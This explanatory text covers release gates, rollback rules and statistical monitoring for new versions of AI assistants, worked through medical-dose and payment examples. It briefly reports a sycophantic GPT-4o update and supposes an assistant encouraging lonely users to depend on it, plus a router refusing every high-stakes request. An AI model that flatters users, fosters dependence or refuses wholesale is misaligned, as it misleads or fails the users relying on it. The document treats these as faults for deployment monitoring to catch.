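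## Release gates and rollback rules

A compute floor gives high-stakes requests more resources, but a new version may still answer them worse than the old one. Operators can limit the damage with release gates and rollback rules. A *release gate* is a test that a new version must pass before it serves more traffic. A *rollback rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which the operator restores the previous version.

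Release gates and rollback rules work best if the operator writes them before seeing any results. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite some testers' doubts. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how the music service Spotify decides on product changes. They argue that a company without an explicit rule cannot control how often it makes the wrong decision, and that its teams may apply different standards.

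### The parts of a rule

A usable rule specifies seven things:

- the slice, including who confirms the detector's flags, since about two thirds of the flags in the running example are wrong
- the metric, such as the share of confirmed high-stakes answers that a clinician grades as failures
- the version to compare with
- the threshold, meaning how much worse the new version may be and how strong the evidence must be
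- the time window, and what happens if too little evidence arrives within it
- the action, such as sending all traffic back to the old version
- the people who may override the rule, and on what grounds

The comparison version can be hard to identify. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, point out that a hosted model may behave differently from one hour to the next under the same name, because the provider can change the model, its system prompt or its safety filters. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore needs its own gate for the provider's updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends giving such a gate a separate threshold for each category of risk instead of one global score. Workday similarly extends its recommendation system to one group of customers at a time, as each group clears its own gate.

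*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines most of these parts to decide when to replace a prediction model. A retrained model first receives 20% of the traffic and then all of it. The program withdraws the new model if its accuracy falls below the old model's by more than a set margin, if the incoming data look corrupted for a sustained period, if the correct answers needed to judge it don't arrive by a deadline, or if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer. The last condition is needed because a bad model can beat an old one that has become even worse.

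The program also has fixed conditions for overrides. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, nobody can retrain the model until the data have been clean for 200 cases in a row or a long waiting period ends. After a rollback for poor accuracy, retraining can resume early only if the old model's accuracy has dropped sharply, enough labelled data are available, the inputs are clean and a minimum time has passed.

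### Proof of harm or proof of safety

A gate can release a new version unless the data show that it is worse, or block it unless the data show that it is not. Let D be the measured increase in the slice's failure rate, s the standard error of that measurement, and m the largest increase the operator will tolerate. At 95% confidence, the two gates are

release unless harm is shown: D − 1.645s ≤ m

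release only if shown to be no worse: D + 1.645s ≤ m

Statisticians call the second gate a *non-inferiority test*. The formulas differ only in a sign, but s grows when there is less data, which makes the first gate easier to pass and the second harder.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both gates on an update that was harmful in one of 32 slices, with 512 test cases per slice. The first gate released the update in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. The average score in the harmed slice fell by 0.022, just over the allowed 0.02, so the first gate would catch a much worse update more often. But it doesn't protect against harm that the sample is too small to reveal.

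In the running example, suppose the limit on high-stakes failures is 2.5% and the operator has one day of data from a 1% canary, or 50 high-stakes answers. The first gate would block the new version only if it failed at least four times, so the version would be released about 86% of the time. The second gate would block every version, because even zero failures in 50 answers is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

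Requiring proof of safety makes sense when failures are severe and the old version is known to be tolerable. It gives the developer a reason to collect enough data, whereas the first gate rewards testing less.

Release gates can delay good versions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, trained it further, and submitted blends of the two versions to a non-inferiority gate. The blends were slightly more accurate on average, at 95.4% to 95.7% compared with 94.8%. But there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit, and every blend failed the gate. Such delays can cause harm. If a new version would cut high-stakes failures from 2% to 1%, each week of waiting would mean 350 avoidable failures.

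Sadeghian and colleagues' results also support lighter gates in some settings. When retraining was weighted no more heavily than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary, and therefore any chance of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. But their score counted every error equally, so the results provide little evidence about slices where one error can outweigh a thousand others.

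An operator can use both gates. Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric has clearly improved, the experiment shows that no "guardrail" metric has worsened by more than its allowed margin, and no metric has clearly deteriorated. The experiment must also pass checks, such as whether users were split between the versions as planned. An assistant's operator could similarly require proof of safety for doses and payments, and monitor dozens of less serious slices for signs of harm.

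### What evidence margins cost

Even a strict-looking limit gives weak protection if a version only has to meet it on a test sample. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, using recorded answers from RouterBench, a benchmark with 19 families of tasks. They wrote six "contracts" for routers, each setting a maximum error rate on answered requests (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of requests the router had to answer (40% or 60%). For each of 20 random splits of the data, they built a set of routers on 20%, audited them on another 20%, and tested the chosen router on the remaining 60%.

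Deploying the cheapest router that met the contract in the audit often led to breaches on the test data. This rule found a router to deploy in 91.82% of cases, but 32.22% of those deployments broke the contract, by an average of 3.15 percentage points. This happened partly because cheap routers tend to perform close to the contract's limits, and partly because choosing the cheapest one that passes favours routers that were lucky in the audit. Choosing a router on one sample and auditing it on another removed the effect of lucky selection, but 21.08% of deployments still broke the contract.

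Hu and colleagues then tried a method called MARC. Its main version uses the audit figures to make cautious estimates of each router's error rate and share of answered requests, allowing for how far the true values might plausibly differ from those figures. A router qualifies only if these estimates clear the limits by at least 5 percentage points. Among the qualifying routers that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest one, MARC picks the one that clears the limits by the most. If none qualifies, it defers the release.

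This reduced broken contracts to 0.73% of deployments. MARC deferred 14.21% of releases, about six percentage points more than the simple rule's 8.18%. On the strictest contract, the share of releases that went ahead fell from 81.32% to 65.00%. Most of the improvement came from choosing a different router, which MARC did in 77.11% of cases, and safer routers cost more to run. When the aim was to minimise average cost, the routers MARC deployed cost about 2.4 times as much per request as those chosen by the simple rule, although the two rules did not deploy in exactly the same cases. The study did not assign a cost to deferred releases.

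The evidence supports margins in general more than it supports MARC. A fixed 10-point margin, with no estimate of uncertainty, had a broken-contract rate of 1.78% and deployed slightly more often than MARC. On a second set of routers that learned from the text of each request, MARC reduced the broken-contract rate from 33.98% to 3.74%, while deployments fell from 81.92% to 69.00% of cases. All of these results came from recorded benchmark answers, with no live users or changing traffic.

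These contracts also cover only average error and the overall share of requests answered. In the running example, a router that refused every high-stakes request would still answer 99.5% of traffic. A slice therefore needs its own limits, its own audit cases and a smaller margin, since a 5-point margin is meaningless when the limit is 2.5%.

### High-confidence policy improvement

The idea of releasing a new policy only when the evidence supports it predates current AI assistants. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed it for reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum level of performance ρ and an acceptable risk of error δ. The algorithm then has to satisfy

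P(it returns a policy that performs below ρ) ≤ δ

The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to search for the most promising policy and keeps the rest for a single safety test, so that luck in the search cannot help a policy pass. The test reweights the old policy's records to estimate how well the new one would perform, then calculates a cautious lower bound on that performance. If the bound is at least the required minimum, ρ, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

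The amount of data needed depends on how the algorithm calculates the bound. The safest method makes no assumption about the shape of the data. On a standard problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, this method needed 900 recorded attempts to improve the policy, or 400 with a limit on how far the new policy could move from the old one. A resampling method needed as few as 50 attempts in some experiments, but its guarantee is only approximate. Across all the experiments, the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, compared with the permitted 5%.

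*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compares a newer method of this kind with the 2015 algorithms and with choosing the policy that looks best. Choosing the best-looking policy did better with up to 500 cases, while the newer method did better with 1,000 or more. Cautious methods are therefore worth using only when they have enough data, which a rare slice lacks.

The guarantee also depends on future users resembling past ones. It covers only average performance, so to protect high-stakes uses, the operator has to apply the test to them separately.

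Repeated releases weaken the guarantee further. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ at 5%, the chance of at least one bad release in ten could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5% over ten releases, an operator can allow 0.5% for each, but every test then needs more data.

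### A gate that gave up a small gain

A cautious gate will sometimes reject a version that would have helped. Guo (2026), in *RAEGL*, gives an example from forecasting how countries' energy intensity, the energy they use per unit of economic output, changes each year. A general model makes the forecasts, and a candidate correction adjusts them by world region. The gate admits the correction only if it meets four conditions:

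1. It improved the forecasts in the years used to select it.
2. Its gain in later calibration years is larger than chance would easily explain.
3. That gain reduces the forecast error by at least 0.0003.
4. The correction helped in every calibration year.

The correction narrowly met the second condition. But its gain was only 0.000119, and it made the forecasts worse in one of the two calibration years, so the gate kept the general model.

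The correction that the gate rejected would have reduced the forecast error over the following five years by 0.000092, or about 0.17%. This small gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The correction would have improved forecasts for 105 countries and worsened them for 94. Forecasts would have improved in sub-Saharan Africa and worsened in East Asia and the Pacific, though Guo treats the regional figures as exploratory.

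In a second dataset, on carbon emissions, Guo found a correction that had looked helpful during selection but later raised the error by 0.9%. Keeping the general model avoided that increase. But this test did not use the full gate, and the correction's early gain of 0.0115 exceeded the 0.0100 minimum set for these data, so the minimum alone would have let it through. The example is better evidence that early gains can disappear than that this gate would have caught the problem.

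### Many slices and repeated looks

An operator who watches many slices will see false alarms. If 40 independent slices are all unchanged and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Rolling back after any alarm would withdraw most harmless versions. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, giving 0.125% per slice. This makes real harm harder to detect, so to keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the operator would need about 2,400 cases per version in the slice instead of 1,140.

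Alternatively, the operator can retest a slice on new requests after its first alarm. On average, two of the 40 unchanged slices would raise a false alarm on the first test. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that any of the 40 fails both tests is under 10%.

A gate that requires proof of safety in every slice needs a different correction. To be released, a harmful version has to pass in its worst slice, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. Schultzberg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both conclude that this gate does not need a stricter confidence level as slices are added. But each added slice gives a good version another chance to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each independent slice, its chance of passing in all of them is less than 11% with ten slices and about 1 in 7,500 with 40. To restore an overall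 chance of 80% with 40 slices, each test needs 99.5% power, which takes nearly three times as many cases.

The Bonferroni correction can make a gate less safe if the gate releases updates unless it finds harm. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, such a gate released the harmful update in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32, because the correction required stronger evidence of harm in each slice as the number of slices grew. But developers need a correction when they test many candidate versions and release any that pass. With 100 slightly harmful candidates, an uncorrected safety test released at least one in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% after dividing the permitted error among the candidates.

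Repeated checks also cause false alarms, because each one is another chance to see an unlucky run of failures. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common monitoring method that compares recent results with a baseline after every observation. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the method raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. Another is an *e-process*, a running score that the operator can check at any time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that compares how likely the results so far would be under two hypotheses. In the running example, these could be failure rates of 4% and 2%:

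- The score starts at 1.
- Each failure multiplies it by 0.04 ÷ 0.02, which doubles it.
- Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, which lowers it by about 2%.

If the true failure rate is 2%, the score's rises and falls balance on average. An alarm set at 20 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever giving a false alarm, even if the operator checks the score after every answer. Five failures in the first 50 cases would bring the score to about 13, and six would bring it to 26 and set off the alarm.

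### How long a canary or shadow run takes

A 1% canary in the running example receives 10,000 requests a day, of which about 50 are high-stakes. Gathering the 1,140 high-stakes cases needed to tell a 2% failure rate from 4% therefore takes about 23 days. If the old version fails at 2% and the new one at 4%, the canary would cause about 23 additional high-stakes failures in that time. Releasing the new version to everyone for the same period would cause about 2,300 additional failures.

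A 10% canary would gather the same evidence in just over two days. It would still cause about 23 extra failures, because that number depends on how many cases the operator needs, not how quickly they arrive. A larger canary is riskier mainly when grading is slow, since more people receive bad answers while reviewers catch up.

Long canaries have other problems. According to Murphy and Underwood, a model's behaviour depends heavily on what users do, which changes over time, and a trial that runs for weeks interferes with the release schedule. Several models may also run at once and influence one another, leaving no stable baseline for comparison.

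A shadow run on all traffic includes 5,000 high-stakes requests a day, so it collects 1,140 in about five and a half hours without exposing anyone to the new version's answers. Running both versions on everything roughly doubles the computing, but running the new version only on the 14,700 requests that the detector flags would add about 1.5%. Spreading the sample over a week would be wise, because questions asked at night may differ from those asked during the day. Grading takes longer than collecting, since the two versions would produce 2,280 high-stakes answers, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 190 hours.

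Shadow runs are even more useful when a gate requires proof of safety. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the operator wants to show that the new one's failure rate is at most half a percentage point higher. If their failures are unrelated, the operator needs about 9,700 cases per version for an 80% chance of showing this. A shadow run would collect them in about two days, while a 1% canary would take about 194 days.

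But users never see the answers from a shadow run, and their next message responds to the old version's answer, so the operator can't learn whether a parent would have understood the new dosing advice or asked a follow-up question. A shadow run also must not carry out real actions, such as sending a payment. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests starting high-risk uses with a shadow run. It recommends a limited release, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set beforehand, where the system directly influences what users do.

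### A rollback rule for the running example

A two-day shadow run would almost certainly expose the new version's higher failure rate. The operator still needs a rollback rule for failures that appear only in live conversations.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Slice | Requests that the detector flags and a reviewer confirms as high-stakes |
| Metric | Failures, as graded by a clinician or payments specialist who does not know which version wrote the answer |
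| Comparison version | The old version, with its model, system prompt and router settings saved together. Its failure rate is 2%, and reviewers check this every week on the traffic it still serves |
| Threshold | The running score described above reaches 20 |
| Time window | From the first canary request until 30 days after full release. If reviewers grade fewer than 200 answers in a week, the new version gets no more traffic until they catch up |
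| Action | Within an hour, return all traffic to the old version. Review the failures and warn affected users where possible. A repaired version starts again with a shadow run |
| Single severe event | After one confirmed answer that could kill someone or cause an irreversible loss of more than $100,000, stop the new version from answering high-stakes requests at once. Within 24 hours, specialists test the old version repeatedly on the same request. If it does not share the fault, withdraw the new version completely. If it does, send such requests to a human |
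| Override | The head of safety and a clinician outside the product team may together delay a rollback for up to 48 hours, in writing, if they believe the old version would do more harm. Nobody may override the response to a severe event before the specialists report |

If the new version fails on 4% of high-stakes requests, the score takes roughly 400 cases on average to reach 20. In the canary, that takes about eight days, during which the new version causes about eight extra failures. After a full release, it causes 100 extra failures a day. If reviewers can grade only 100 answers a day, the alarm takes about four days to trigger, allowing 400 extra failures. The operator should therefore add reviewers as the release grows, or keep the release small until there is enough evidence to judge the new version.

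The old version needs a weekly check because the 5% false-alarm limit depends on that version still failing on 2% of questions. If a flu outbreak brought harder questions and both versions began failing on 3%, the rule could cause the new version to be withdrawn even though it was no worse than the old one. The operator would then need to restart the score with 3% as the baseline.

A severe event needs a separate trigger because a single failure only doubles the score. One severe event also doesn't prove that the new version is worse. If one in 1,000 high-stakes failures could kill someone, the old version would produce a potentially fatal answer about once every ten days when serving all traffic. The rule therefore pauses the new version first and compares the two afterwards.

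### What a rollback cannot repair

Rolling back the software does not recover a payment or undo a dose that someone has taken, so for irreversible actions, a check before each action is better than a quick rollback. A rollback can also leave behind things the new version created, such as notes about a user that the old version will later read.

Some harm appears too late for the rule to help. Suppose bad advice about a medicine takes 30 days to cause visible damage, and reviewers don't recognise the advice as bad when they grade it. A full release would cause 3,000 extra high-stakes failures before the first sign of trouble. A 1% canary would cause 30, which is a reason to expand slowly even when early results look good. A longer window also helps, but only if the operator can still connect later harm to the version that caused it.

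The previous version may also have serious faults, as OpenAI's restored version of GPT-4o did. If both versions give dangerous advice, the operator needs another option, such as passing the question to a human or refusing to answer and referring the user to a pharmacist. The old version also has to remain available, and a company that rents its model may find that the provider has already withdrawn the old one. Murphy and Underwood note that building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months, and that even a change to the system prompt may need days or weeks of testing.

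Comparing each release only with the one before it can let harm build up. If the gate allows an increase of half a percentage point each time, four releases could raise the high-stakes failure rate from 2% to 4% without breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or limiting total deterioration. An absolute limit on the high-stakes failure rate would also stop this gradual increase.

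A rule can respond only to behaviour that someone measures. In the running example, reviewers grade only answers about doses and payments, so the gate would miss it if the assistant began encouraging lonely users to depend on it. Adding more metrics helps with known problems but causes more false alarms. For unknown problems, the operator has to rely on complaints, open-ended testing and experts who have the authority to stop a release over a concern they cannot yet quantify.
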